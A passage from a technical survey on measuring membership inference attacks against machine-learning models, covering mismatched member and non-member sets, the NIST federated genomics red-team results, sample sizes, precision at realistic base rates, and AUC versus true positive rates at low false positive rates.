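The WikiMIA members are pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are about events from 2023 on. Guessing membership from only the latest date mentioned in the text beat the best attack. The flaw in the Gutenberg set is more surprising, because its creators had tried to prevent this problem by restricting both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. However, the non-members joined the online collection later, and by then the standard preface had changed, for example from links ending in ".htm" to ".html".

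These tests are for large models trained on web data, where nobody outside the developer can control the training data. The check works the same way for a federated test, and the class rule above is a simple version of it.

A baseline that fails to separate members from non-members doesn't prove that the two groups match. LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, was filtered to make the groups hard to separate. Using image features, Emelyanov and colleagues got a true positive rate of 1.1% at a false positive rate of 1%, which is about chance, and considered the set mostly unaffected by differences between the groups. Das and colleagues had already reached 8.9% using the captions, because the non-members' captions were machine translations that lacked some unusual characters found in the originals. Several baselines are therefore worth trying, including some that look for rare giveaways.

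*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses another version of the check. It runs the same attack on a "blind" model trained on different data. Any success against the blind model must come from differences between the groups, so the evidence of leakage is how much more accurate the attack is on the target model. This could also work for attacks on updates. For the word-list attack, an evaluator could run the subset test on updates from a participant that had none of the tested reviews. If "members" still matched more often than "non-members", the two groups would differ in how common their words are.

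When only mismatched negatives are available, a statistical correction can help, but it can also miss some of the leakage. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, estimate a lower limit on leakage, $\mu$, which is zero when there is no leakage and larger when members and non-members are easier to tell apart. For an image classifier, matched negatives gave 0.76. Using strongly brightened images as negatives doubled this to 1.51. The correction lowered the estimate to 0.42, which does not overstate the leakage but misses almost half of what the matched test found.

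A random split before training is better, as Das and colleagues recommend, and someone running a federated experiment can usually arrange one by having each participant set aside some of its own records. If the unit is a person, the split has to be by person, or the same people will be on both sides. Property tests need controls of their own, since batches with and without the property can differ in other ways.

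### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025, NIST ran a red-team exercise in which outsiders attacked federated models it had prepared. The attackers did not design the test or know the answers. One entrant described the membership part in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026).

The models predicted the seed coat colour of soybean plants, in four categories, from 125,767 gene variants per plant. NIST split the data into five parts. Four clients trained on one part each, and no client used the fifth. The attacker acted as a malicious server that could query each client's model but not look inside it. For each client, it also had between 23 and 95 "relevant" records that might be members, and between 20 and 83 "external" records that certainly were not. Client 4 colluded with the server and revealed which records were its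 own.

For each of 73 challenge records, the attacker had to say which client had trained on it, if any. The three tiers of protection were none, $\varepsilon = 200$ (weak) and $\varepsilon = 10$ (strong).

De Carvalho Bertoli's attack combined several weak signals:

1. Seven standard classifiers learned to separate relevant from external records using the target model's outputs. Their training labels were poor. For Client 4, only 13 of the 23 relevant records were really members.
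2. An eighth classifier took the seven results and the model's loss on the record, and learned from Client 4's true labels how to combine them.
3. The attacker adjusted this classifier to each of the other clients using that client's external records.
4. It assigned a record to the highest-scoring client if the score was high for that client and at least 50% above the average across clients. Otherwise it answered "none". In the original entry, the attacker had settled conflicts by looking at the score distributions.

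The paper compares the results with seven baselines, one of them also by de Carvalho Bertoli:

| Protection | This attack | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 73 (53.4%) | 22 of 73 (30.1%) |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 28 of 73 (38.4%) | 21 of 73 (28.8%) |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 18 of 73 (24.7%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) |

The attack was right 53.4% of the time, about twice as often as chance, because the test had five possible answers and random assignment would be right about 26% of the time. In a balanced yes/no test, the same score would be close to guessing. The paper calls its result consistent with the 53% to 60% that good membership attacks typically reach, but those figures come from yes/no tests and aren't comparable.

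De Carvalho Bertoli found the attack's lead over the best baseline statistically significant without protection but not at $\varepsilon = 200$. With strong protection, the attack did no better than chance. The drop between no protection and $\varepsilon = 200$ may not be due to noise alone, because the unprotected models also used a different optimizer and type of normalization layer. The two protected tiers shared a design, so the comparison between them has fewer confounds.

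All the models had trained for 100 passes over small datasets with very many features, which encourages memorization and so helps the attacker. To see how protection affects accuracy, de Carvalho Bertoli simulated more ordinary federated training, with 1, 5 or 20 local passes in each of 50 rounds. Accuracy at predicting the colour was around 93% without protection and 80% to 85% at $\varepsilon = 200$. The model largely failed to learn at $\varepsilon = 10$, the setting that stopped the attack, with accuracy between 16% and 47%, where guessing gives about 25%.

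### How many cases the test needs

The exercise did not publish the answers for all clients, so de Carvalho Bertoli measured detection at low false positive rates only for Client 4, with 13 members and 103 non-members. The non-members were all the other labelled records, including challenge records that were not Client 4's. The test was therefore whether a record was in Client 4's data, and other clients had probably trained on some of the non-members.

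With 13 members, the true positive rate moves in steps of 1/13, or 7.7 percentage points, as the paper warns. With 103 non-members, each false positive adds 0.97 percentage points to the false positive rate, so a limit of 1% allows one false positive and a limit of 3% allows three. The paper compares the combined attack with a simplified version of LiRA, a well-known attack that judges a record by comparing its loss with the losses expected for non-members. The table converts the published rates back into counts and adds 95% intervals.

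| Protection | False positives allowed | Combined attack: members found | 95% interval | Simplified LiRA: members found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 of 13 | 19–75% | 12 of 13 | 64–100% |
| None | 3 | 13 of 13 | 75–100% | 13 of 13 | 75–100% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 1 | 4 of 13 | 9–61% | 0 of 13 | 0–25% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 3 | 5 of 13 | 14–68% | 1 of 13 | 0–36% |
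| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 1 or 3 | 0 of 13 | 0–25% | 0 of 13 | 0–25% |

These are exact binomial intervals (also called Clopper–Pearson intervals). For 4 of 13, the lower end is the true rate at which finding four *or more* members would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{13}\binom{13}{k}p^k(1-p)^{13-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.091.$$

The upper end, about 0.614, is the rate at which finding four *or fewer* would have that probability. So the published 30.77% is compatible with an attack that finds anywhere from one in eleven members to three in five.

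The paper concludes that the combined attack still detects leakage at $\varepsilon = 200$, where LiRA collapses. With one false positive allowed, the two attacks differ by four records. If they were equally good and differed on four records, all four would favour the same attack one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but weak grounds for a ranking. The zeros at $\varepsilon = 10$ are also weaker evidence than they look, since an attack that finds one member in five would miss all 13 about 5% of the time.

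An evaluator needs about 80 members to estimate a true positive rate of around 30% to within 10 points either way, and about 330 to estimate it to within 5. These must be separate units. A subject-level test with ten people and 100 records each has only ten cases. If the attack is right about nine of them, the 95% confidence interval is 55% to nearly 100%, however many records the attack used.

Low false positive rates need far more non-members. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false positives among $n$ independent non-members is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $f$, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

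$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

| False positive rate to rule out | Non-members needed, with no false positives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that an attack's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members if there are no false positives, and about 4,700 if there is one. Client 4 has 103 non-members, so even zero false positives would only show that the rate is below 2.9%. With one false positive, the observed rate would be 0.97%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%.

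An attack that uses non-members to choose its threshold has the same problem. Chang and colleagues tried this on an image dataset, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.5%. With 100 non-members to set the threshold, the attack found 0.5% of the members, no better than chance. With 500 it found 5.5%, and with 5,000 it found 6.5%. Half a percent of 100 records is half a record, so 100 non-members were too few to locate the threshold.

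## Precision, accuracy and the base rate

A test with enough members and non-members gives reliable estimates of the true and false positive rates. But an attacker who gets a "yes" about someone needs to know the probability that the answer is right, which is the attack's precision. Precision changes with the base rate.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose the attacker checks $N$ records and a share $\pi$ of them are members. The attack flags $\pi N \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ members and $(1-\pi)N \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ non-members. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the members' share of everything flagged:

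$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Here is the invented attack from the first section, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.15, on 10,000 records:

| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 750 of 5,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 600 of 1,000 | 1,350 of 9,000 | 31% |
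| 1% | 60 of 100 | 1,485 of 9,900 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 1,499 of 9,990 | 0.4% |

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPV}}{1-\mathrm{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

A positive answer multiplies the attacker's prior odds by TPR/FPR, which is a property of the attack. The prior odds depend on the situation in which someone uses it. The invented attack has a ratio of 4, so at a base rate of 1%, a positive answer raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of 3.9%.

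The odds form also gives the ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate that an attack needs to reach a given precision. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which requires a ratio of 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10% and 1,881 at 1%. At a base rate of 1%, an attack that finds 60% of members would therefore need a false positive rate of about 0.03%.

Differential privacy limits this ratio. In its strict form, any output is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely with a given record in the data as without it. This includes the output "member", so TPR/FPR can't exceed $e^\varepsilon$. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on precision this way, including for the common version of differential privacy that allows a small probability of failure. In the strict form, the output "member" can raise a 1%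 probability of membership to at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon = 1$ and 36% when $\varepsilon = 4$. When $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee by itself rules out very little, even though the attack in the NIST genomics exercise did no better than chance at that setting.

### The 2019 precision figures at a base rate of 1%

Melis and colleagues reported the precision of their word-list attack but not how many members and non-members they tested. If the numbers were equal, as is usual, the number of false positives per member, $1/\text{precision} - 1$, is also the false positive rate.

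The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members. The attack flags all 100 members, so its precision is 100 divided by the total number flagged.

| Data and batch size | Published precision | FPR | Non-members flagged, of 9,900 | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-health, 32 | 0.92 | 8.7% | 861 | 100/961 = 10% |
| Yelp-health, 64 | 0.84 | 19% | 1,886 | 100/1,986 = 5.0% |
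| Yelp-health, 128 | 0.75 | 33% | 3,300 | 100/3,400 = 2.9% |
| Yelp-health, 256 | 0.66 | 52% | 5,100 | 100/5,200 = 1.9% |
| Yelp-health, 512 | 0.62 | 61% | 6,068 | 100/6,168 = 1.6% |
| FourSquare, 100 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 100/200 = 50% |
| FourSquare, 200 | 0.98 | 2.0% | 202 | 100/302 = 33% |
| FourSquare, 500 | 0.91 | 9.9% | 979 | 100/1,079 = 9.3% |
| FourSquare, 1,000 | 0.76 | 32% | 3,126 | 100/3,226 = 3.1% |
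| FourSquare, 2,000 | 0.62 | 61% | 6,068 | 100/6,168 = 1.6% |

If two attacks have the same recall on a balanced test set, precisions of 0.99 and 0.92 mean that their false positive rates differ by a factor of nearly nine. At a base rate of 1%, about half of the first attack's positive predictions would be correct, compared with about a tenth of the second's.

The converted figures are rough. A published 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995 before rounding, so the precision at a 1% base rate could be anywhere between 40% and 67%. The figures also depend on the assumption that the test used equal numbers of members and non-members. If Melis and colleagues had tested two non-members for every member, the false positive rate behind the 0.92 would be 4.3%, and the precision at a 1% base rate would be 19% instead of 10%. With one non-member for every two members, the precision would be 5.5%.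 The conversion also assumes that the 9,900 non-members are like the ones in the test, but people from another city, for example, would hardly ever match a New York location profile.

### What a "no" is worth

A negative answer is evidence too. It multiplies the prior odds of membership by

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the invented attack, this ratio is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, so a "no" roughly halves the odds of membership. For the word-list attack, the ratio is zero, so a "no" rules out membership if recall really is 1.

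Precision does not account for negative answers, so it can make an attack seem hardly better than guessing. Suppose an attack identifies every member but also labels 61% of non-members as members. In a test with equal groups, its precision is 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at (1 + 0.39)/2, or 0.69, because that measure also counts the 39% of non-members it identifies correctly.

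An attacker could use this to shorten a list of candidates, then run a second attack on those who remain. With Yelp batches of 32, the first attack would rule out 9,039 of the 10,000 people and leave 961, including all 100 members. If the second attack were the invented one, and its errors were independent of the first attack's, it would flag 60 members and about 129 non-members. That is a precision of 32%, compared with at most about 10% for either attack alone. Two attacks on the same training run may well share some errors, which would make the gain smaller.

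When the base rate is low, a "no" gives the attacker little information about a particular person, because the attacker already thought that person was probably not a member. A "no" is more informative when most people are members. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its vaccinated staff, who make up 95% of all staff. A reliable "no" for a staff member then reveals that they are unvaccinated.

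Some attacks are much better at identifying non-members than members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues ran the simple loss-based attack on an image classifier, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. Its balanced accuracy was 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. Carlini and colleagues call the attack practically useless for inferring membership. An attack with the opposite pattern would have the same balanced accuracy but be a much greater threat to privacy in most situations, because being in a dataset is usually the sensitive fact.

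### High precision with almost no recall

Jayaraman and colleagues report a case in which an attack has nearly perfect precision but identifies very few members. They trained a classifier on 10,000 customers' purchase records and compared several attacks on it. One was the loss-based attack with a well-chosen threshold. No threshold could bring its false positive rate below about 10%, because about 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero.

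Their own attack, Morgan, avoids those records. It flags a record only if its loss is low but not extremely low, and if adding a little random noise to the record nearly always raises the loss. The noise test is based on the idea that training tends to leave the model at a local minimum of the loss around each record it has seen.

| Attack | Members found | Non-members flagged | Advantage | Precision, equal groups | Precision, 10 non-members per member |
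|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | About 96% | About 35% | 0.60 | 73% | 21% |
| Morgan | About 0.1% | About 0.002% | 0.001 | 98% | 97.5% |

The numbers of members found and non-members flagged were calculated from the published advantage and precision. The Morgan attack found only about ten of the 10,000 members, with less than one false positive on average.

The loss-based results agree closely with the formula. From a precision of 73.0% with equal groups, the odds form predicts 57.5% with two non-members per member and 21.3% with ten. Jayaraman and colleagues measured 57.6% and 21.2%. For the Morgan attack, the formula predicts about 83% with ten non-members per member, well below the 97.5% they measured. They chose new thresholds for each ratio, which may explain the gap, and the measured precision is very uncertain because it is based on only about ten flagged records.

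*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) concludes from cases like this that precision is a suitable measure and recall is irrelevant, because high precision shows that privacy can fail for a small subset of people even when recall is low. That is a good reason not to dismiss Morgan for its tiny advantage, but recall still matters. An attack that finds ten people in 10,000 is useful to an attacker willing to expose anybody, but one who wants to know about Alice will almost certainly get a "no", which leaves the odds that she is a member practically unchanged. The word-list attack has the opposite strengths, and only its recall shows that its negative answers are reliable.

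### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and advantage

Accuracy also changes with the base rate, since it equals $\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$. At a base rate of 1%, always answering "no" is right 99% of the time. The invented attack would be right about 85% of the time, and the word-list attack with Yelp batches of 32 about 91%. Both are less accurate than always answering "no", even though a "yes" from the word-list attack makes membership about ten times as likely as before. Answering "yes" raises accuracy only if the answer is more likely right than wrong, which at this base rate requires a TPR/FPR above 99.

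Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because it is the accuracy the attack would have at a base rate of 50%, where always answering "no" scores 0.50. The word-list attack's balanced accuracy of 0.69 in its worst case corresponds to an advantage of 0.39, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

Yeom and colleagues deliberately left base rates out of their measure. In their coin-flip game, the fresh record comes from the whole population, not just the part outside the training set. Any given record is therefore as likely to be drawn from the training set as from the population, so the attacker can do better than chance only by using the model. Advantage measures how much the model leaks. It does not measure what the attacker should believe about a person afterwards, which also depends on what the attacker believed before.

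Advantage also gives the two error rates equal weight. To see which attackers this suits, suppose that exposing a member is worth $V$ to the attacker and wrongly naming a non-member costs $C$. The average gain per person checked is

$$\pi V\,\mathrm{TPR} - (1-\pi)\,C\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

This is proportional to TPR − FPR only when $\pi V = (1-\pi)C$. The gain from a success must therefore equal the loss from a false accusation at a base rate of 50%, and be 99 times that loss at 1%.

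Take the invented attack at its three thresholds, with 10,000 people, a base rate of 1% and a success worth ten times the cost of a mistake:

| Threshold | Advantage | Members exposed | Non-members named | Net gain, in units of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 85 | 4,455 | −3,605 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 60 | 1,485 | −885 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 30 | 198 | +102 |

The threshold with the lowest advantage is the only one worth using, though a company that sends advertisements to suspected patients might still prefer 0.3, since a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing. Someone who accuses a firm of training on private records without permission needs each accusation to be correct. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who generates possible training records and uses membership inference to pick out the real ones. Missing some real records does little harm, but every false positive makes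 the result less useful.

F1 is another way to combine two measures into one. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}.$$

F1 works poorly here. With equal groups, always answering "member" gives a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The invented attack scores only 0.69, although its positive answers are far more reliable. Morgan scores about 0.002. F1 leaves out true negatives, which are the non-members correctly identified, and the score for guessing changes with the base rate. An evaluator who reports precision, recall and the base rate does not need to report F1 as well.

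### Which base rate is realistic?

Jayaraman and colleagues argue that a base rate of 50% is usually unrealistic. In their example, a hospital trains a model on patients admitted with symptoms during an epidemic. The non-members are everyone else in the city or district, so members are a small minority. In a theoretical case with $\varepsilon = 5$, a false positive rate of 1% and 100 non-members per member, they show that the advantage could be as high as 0.98 while precision is close to 0.5. They conclude that advantage "grossly overestimates" the threat.

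Precision needs to be compared with the base rate. If 1% of people have a health condition and an attack identifies them with a precision of 0.5, the attacker is wrong about half of the people flagged. Comparing this to a coin toss is misleading, because the probability that a flagged person has the condition has risen from 1% to 50%, which is a large change in what the attacker knows about that person's health. With ten members for every non-member, an attack that always answers "member" has a precision of 91%, so the 96.5% that the loss-based attack reached on the purchase data in that setting is less impressive than it sounds.

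The same comparison changes how to interpret Jayaraman and colleagues' results for differentially private models. The best attack's precision was about 48% with two non-members per member and about 17% with ten. They treat these models as not vulnerable when non-members outnumber members, but both figures correspond to a TPR/FPR of about 2. A "yes" was therefore about equally strong evidence of membership in both settings, and precision fell because members were rarer.

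In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set a stricter standard. They require a precision of at least 95%, so that a person can't plausibly deny having been in the data. They assume a base rate of 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. At that base rate, 95% precision requires a TPR/FPR of at least 171. The best FourSquare result, with a ratio of 99, would fail because its precision would be 92%. They also require the attack to work at a false positive rate near zero.

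*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* takes the point about deniability further. If the training data cover a whole population, the base rate is 100% and nobody needs an attack to infer membership. If they don't, an attacker who knows only a few facts about a neighbour may have found a different person who shares them. This second argument is weaker against an attacker who holds the exact record, as membership inference normally assumes, and weakest when the record is as distinctive as a full location history. An attack could also cause harm without near-certainty, since an insurer might act on a probability of 50% and a journalist might start asking questions at 10%.

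The main reply to Jayaraman and colleagues is that the base rate is not always low, because an attacker may already know something about the target. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who can query models from two medical studies of different conditions and knows that a person took part in one of them, but not which. The base rate for each study is then close to 50%. Weighting false positives and false negatives equally also suits this attacker, because wrongly placing the person in one study means wrongly excluding them from the other.

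Collaborative learning can easily produce this situation. Suppose a server knows that a patient's record is somewhere in the joint data, perhaps because every patient with the disease is in it, and wants to know which hospital treated the patient. If the hospitals are of equal size, the base rate for each is 50% with two hospitals, 10% with ten and 1% with 100. With two hospitals, a negative answer from the word-list attack is as revealing as a positive one, because ruling out one hospital with certainty identifies the other. If the attack had the 8.7% false positive rate from the Yelp test with batches of 32, testing the wrong hospital would identify the right one 91% of the time.

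The relevant base rate is specific to an attacker and a target. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) defines it as the attacker's own prior probability that a given person is in the data. *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) adds that side information can give an attacker a more informative prior than the true population rate, but only if it bears on who is in the data. Not knowing whether someone is a member doesn't justify a prior of 50%. An attacker who assumes 50% when the true base rate is 1% will believe that a "yes" from the invented attack is right 80% of the time, when it is actually right about one time in 26.

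The precision of property inference also depends on the base rate, which is the share of batches that have the property. In the main tests by Melis and colleagues, half of the batches had it. Suppose an attack flags 90% of the batches of Bob's photos that include Alice and 10% of those that don't. Its precision is 90% if Alice is in half of the batches, but only 8% if she is in one in 100.

Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. Sometimes the attacker doesn't know it either, a condition that *ImpMIA* (2025) tests. But readers still need precision to know how likely a "yes" about a person is to be correct, and the evaluator can report it for several base rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues) does this for 1%, 10%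 and 50%. The table shows one of its results, for LiRA against an image classifier at a false positive rate of about 0.1%, alongside two of the converted results for the word-list attack.

| Attack | Recall | Precision at 1% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, Yelp batches of 32 | 100% | 10% | 56% | 92% |
| Word list, Yelp batches of 512 | 100% | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
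| LiRA, image classifier | 10% | 51% | 92% | 99% |

At a base rate of 50%, LiRA and the word-list attack with small batches both seem highly reliable. At 1%, a positive result from LiRA is about five times as likely to be correct as one from the word-list attack, although LiRA misses nine in ten members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues favour base rates of 10% or less, but they don't claim that moderate precision makes an attack harmless, because the people it flags may still become targets for further investigation.

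## AUC and detection at low false positive rates

Each precision figure in the previous section applies to a single threshold. An attack that produces scores has many possible thresholds, and the evaluator may not know which one an attacker would choose. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance across all of them in one number.

### Computing an AUC from nine scores

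Suppose an attack gives four members the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives five non-members 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. It equals the fraction of all member and non-member pairs in which the member scores higher, with each tie counted as half a pair.

| Member's score | Non-members with a lower score | Ties | Points |
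|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 15.5 points from 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.775.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all nine would leave it unchanged. The calculation needs no threshold. The base rate doesn't affect the AUC either, because each comparison takes one member and one non-member. Adding a copy of every non-member would double both the points and the pairs, so the AUC would stay the same.

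The same number is the average of the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d(\mathrm{FPR}).$$

In the example, the shares of members that outscore each of the five non-members are 25%, 62.5% (counting the tie as half), 100%, 100% and 100%. Their mean, 77.5%, is the AUC. This average gives every false positive rate equal weight, so the range below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the AUC, while the range above 50% can add up to 0.5. But a threshold that flags half of all non-members is useless to an attacker looking for rare members.

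### A slight shift, or a few exposed members

Two hypothetical attacks show how much this weighting matters. In attack A, scores are normally distributed, and members score half a standard deviation higher on average than non-members. In attack B, 5% of members score higher than every non-member, and the other 95% have the same score distribution as non-members.

For A, the difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.64$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For B, the exposed members score higher than the non-member in every comparison and the rest do so in half, so the AUC is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$.

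At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ranking reverses and B detects more members than A. A's threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' mean, which is 2.59 above the members' mean, so A detects only 0.48% of members. B still detects all of its exposed members.

| False positive rate | TPR of attack A | TPR of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
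| 10% | 22% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 53% |

The ROC curves for A and B cross at a false positive rate of about 2.6%. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, a limit of 0.1% allows ten false positives, at which A would find 48 members and B about 510. If 1% of the candidates were members, a positive prediction at this limit would be correct 4.6% of the time for A and 34% for B. With a slightly higher threshold, an attacker using B could identify 500 members with no false positives. B therefore suits anyone who needs to be certain, though an advertiser who doesn't mind errors would do better with A.

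Real attacks can differ in the same way. *LeakBoost* (2026) presents an attack on image classifiers that builds an artificial image that produces the same internal activity in the model as the tested image, then examines the gradients. Against one classifier, the attack's AUC was 0.653, slightly below the 0.675 of the same gradient test on the original image. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the attack found 30.5% of members, while the test on the original image found 1.6%.

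In federated learning, *United We Defend* compares seven attacks that follow a record over many training rounds. Ten clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes. Four of the results without a defence were:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SeqMIA | 0.89 | 10.6% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.82 | 12.4% |
| FTA-L | 0.80 | 2.2% |
| Loss-Series | 0.65 | 10.5% |

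Loss-Series had the lowest AUC of all seven attacks, but found nearly five times as many members as FTA-L at the strict threshold.

Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the choice of measure. When two of the clients used differentially private training, the AUC of Loss-Series fell from 0.65 to 0.54, but its true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 15.6%. Both can happen at once if the attack exposes about 16% of members while the other members score slightly lower than non-members on average.

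### The case for low false positive rates

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticized papers for reporting accuracy, precision and recall for members but not how often the attacks wrongly flagged non-members. They found that the best attacks of the time could not achieve both high accuracy and a low false positive rate. The current practice of reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate comes mainly from later work by Carlini and colleagues.

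Carlini and colleagues argue that some mistakes do more harm than others, as in the examples of the previous section, and that security shouldn't be judged by an average. They imagine an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. Its balanced accuracy is $0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 50.05\%$. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about every user has the same balanced accuracy but is practically useless. The AUC doesn't distinguish the two attacks well either. Carlini and colleagues put the first attack's AUC at about 51%, though the calculation gives 50.05%.

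Their real example was the simple loss-based attack, which had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. At every false positive rate below 20%, it did no better than chance, and at 0.1% it found no members. This happens because a model has a very low loss on easy images whether or not it trained on them, so easy non-members are mixed in with the members at the top of the ranking.

LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed instead, corrects for this one record at a time:

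1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of data, so that half of them include the record and half do not.
2. It measures each shadow model's confidence in the record's correct label, on a scale where the values are roughly normal.
3. It fits one normal distribution to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. It measures the target model's confidence and computes the likelihood ratio of the two distributions. For an easy image, they nearly coincide and the ratio stays close to 1.

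On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, this raised balanced accuracy only from 59.4% to 63.8%, but it raised the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate from zero to 8.4%. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images had a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, but still found 2.2% of members at that false positive rate.

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or 0.001% can then summarize the curve. Many later papers follow these recommendations. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends reporting AUC and balanced accuracy alongside the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and also at 0.1% or lower if the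 sample is large enough.

### What a low-FPR figure can miss

Attack A finds only 0.48% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it reveals a little about everybody, and this information can accumulate across a person's records. Suppose a person has 100 records, all members or all non-members, and the attacker averages their scores. If the errors are independent, membership shifts the average by five standard deviations, compared with half a standard deviation for a single record. The attacker would then identify 97% of people whose records are members at the same false positive rate. A phone can hold thousands of its owner's messages, so the owner may be identifiable even when the record-level detection rate is near zero.

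The measure also depends on a few extreme scores. Suppose attack B is tested on 1,000 non-members, and two of them are near-copies of training photos that score as high as the exposed members. The AUC falls only from 0.525 to 0.524, but the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate falls from 5.1% to about 2.5%, because that limit allows only one false positive. Small samples make this worse, as the NIST genomics exercise showed, and *LeakBoost* treats results at false positive rates below 0.1% as unstable even with 10,000 non-members.

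A third attack, C, is the mirror image of B. It gives 5% of non-members a lower score than any member and can't distinguish the rest from members. Its AUC is also 0.525, but its true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate is 0.11%, barely better than chance. An attacker who already suspects that someone is a member, such as the one looking for unvaccinated hospital staff in the earlier example, could still learn a lot from C.

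An auditor can also use confident exclusion to estimate how much a model has memorised. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) reason that because members and non-members come from the same population, about the same share of each should be hard for a model that has never seen them. In many image classifiers, however, nearly all the high-loss records are non-members. Training lowered the loss of the hard members, which are the records that LiRA identifies best. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, the share of non-members that the simple loss-based attack could confidently exclude predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For language models, whose losses had a more symmetric distribution, the loss-based attack's AUC was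 the better predictor.

### Measuring other parts of the curve

Three measures cover what the usual pair leaves out.

**Partial AUC** is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. It depends less on one threshold than a single true positive rate does. *LeakBoost* uses a limit of 1% and doesn't rescale the result, so a perfect attack scores 0.01 and guessing scores 0.00005. Dividing by 0.01 gives the average true positive rate over the range, which is easier to read. In the comparison above, the attack's 0.001701 becomes 17% and the original gradient test's 0.000085 becomes 0.85%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

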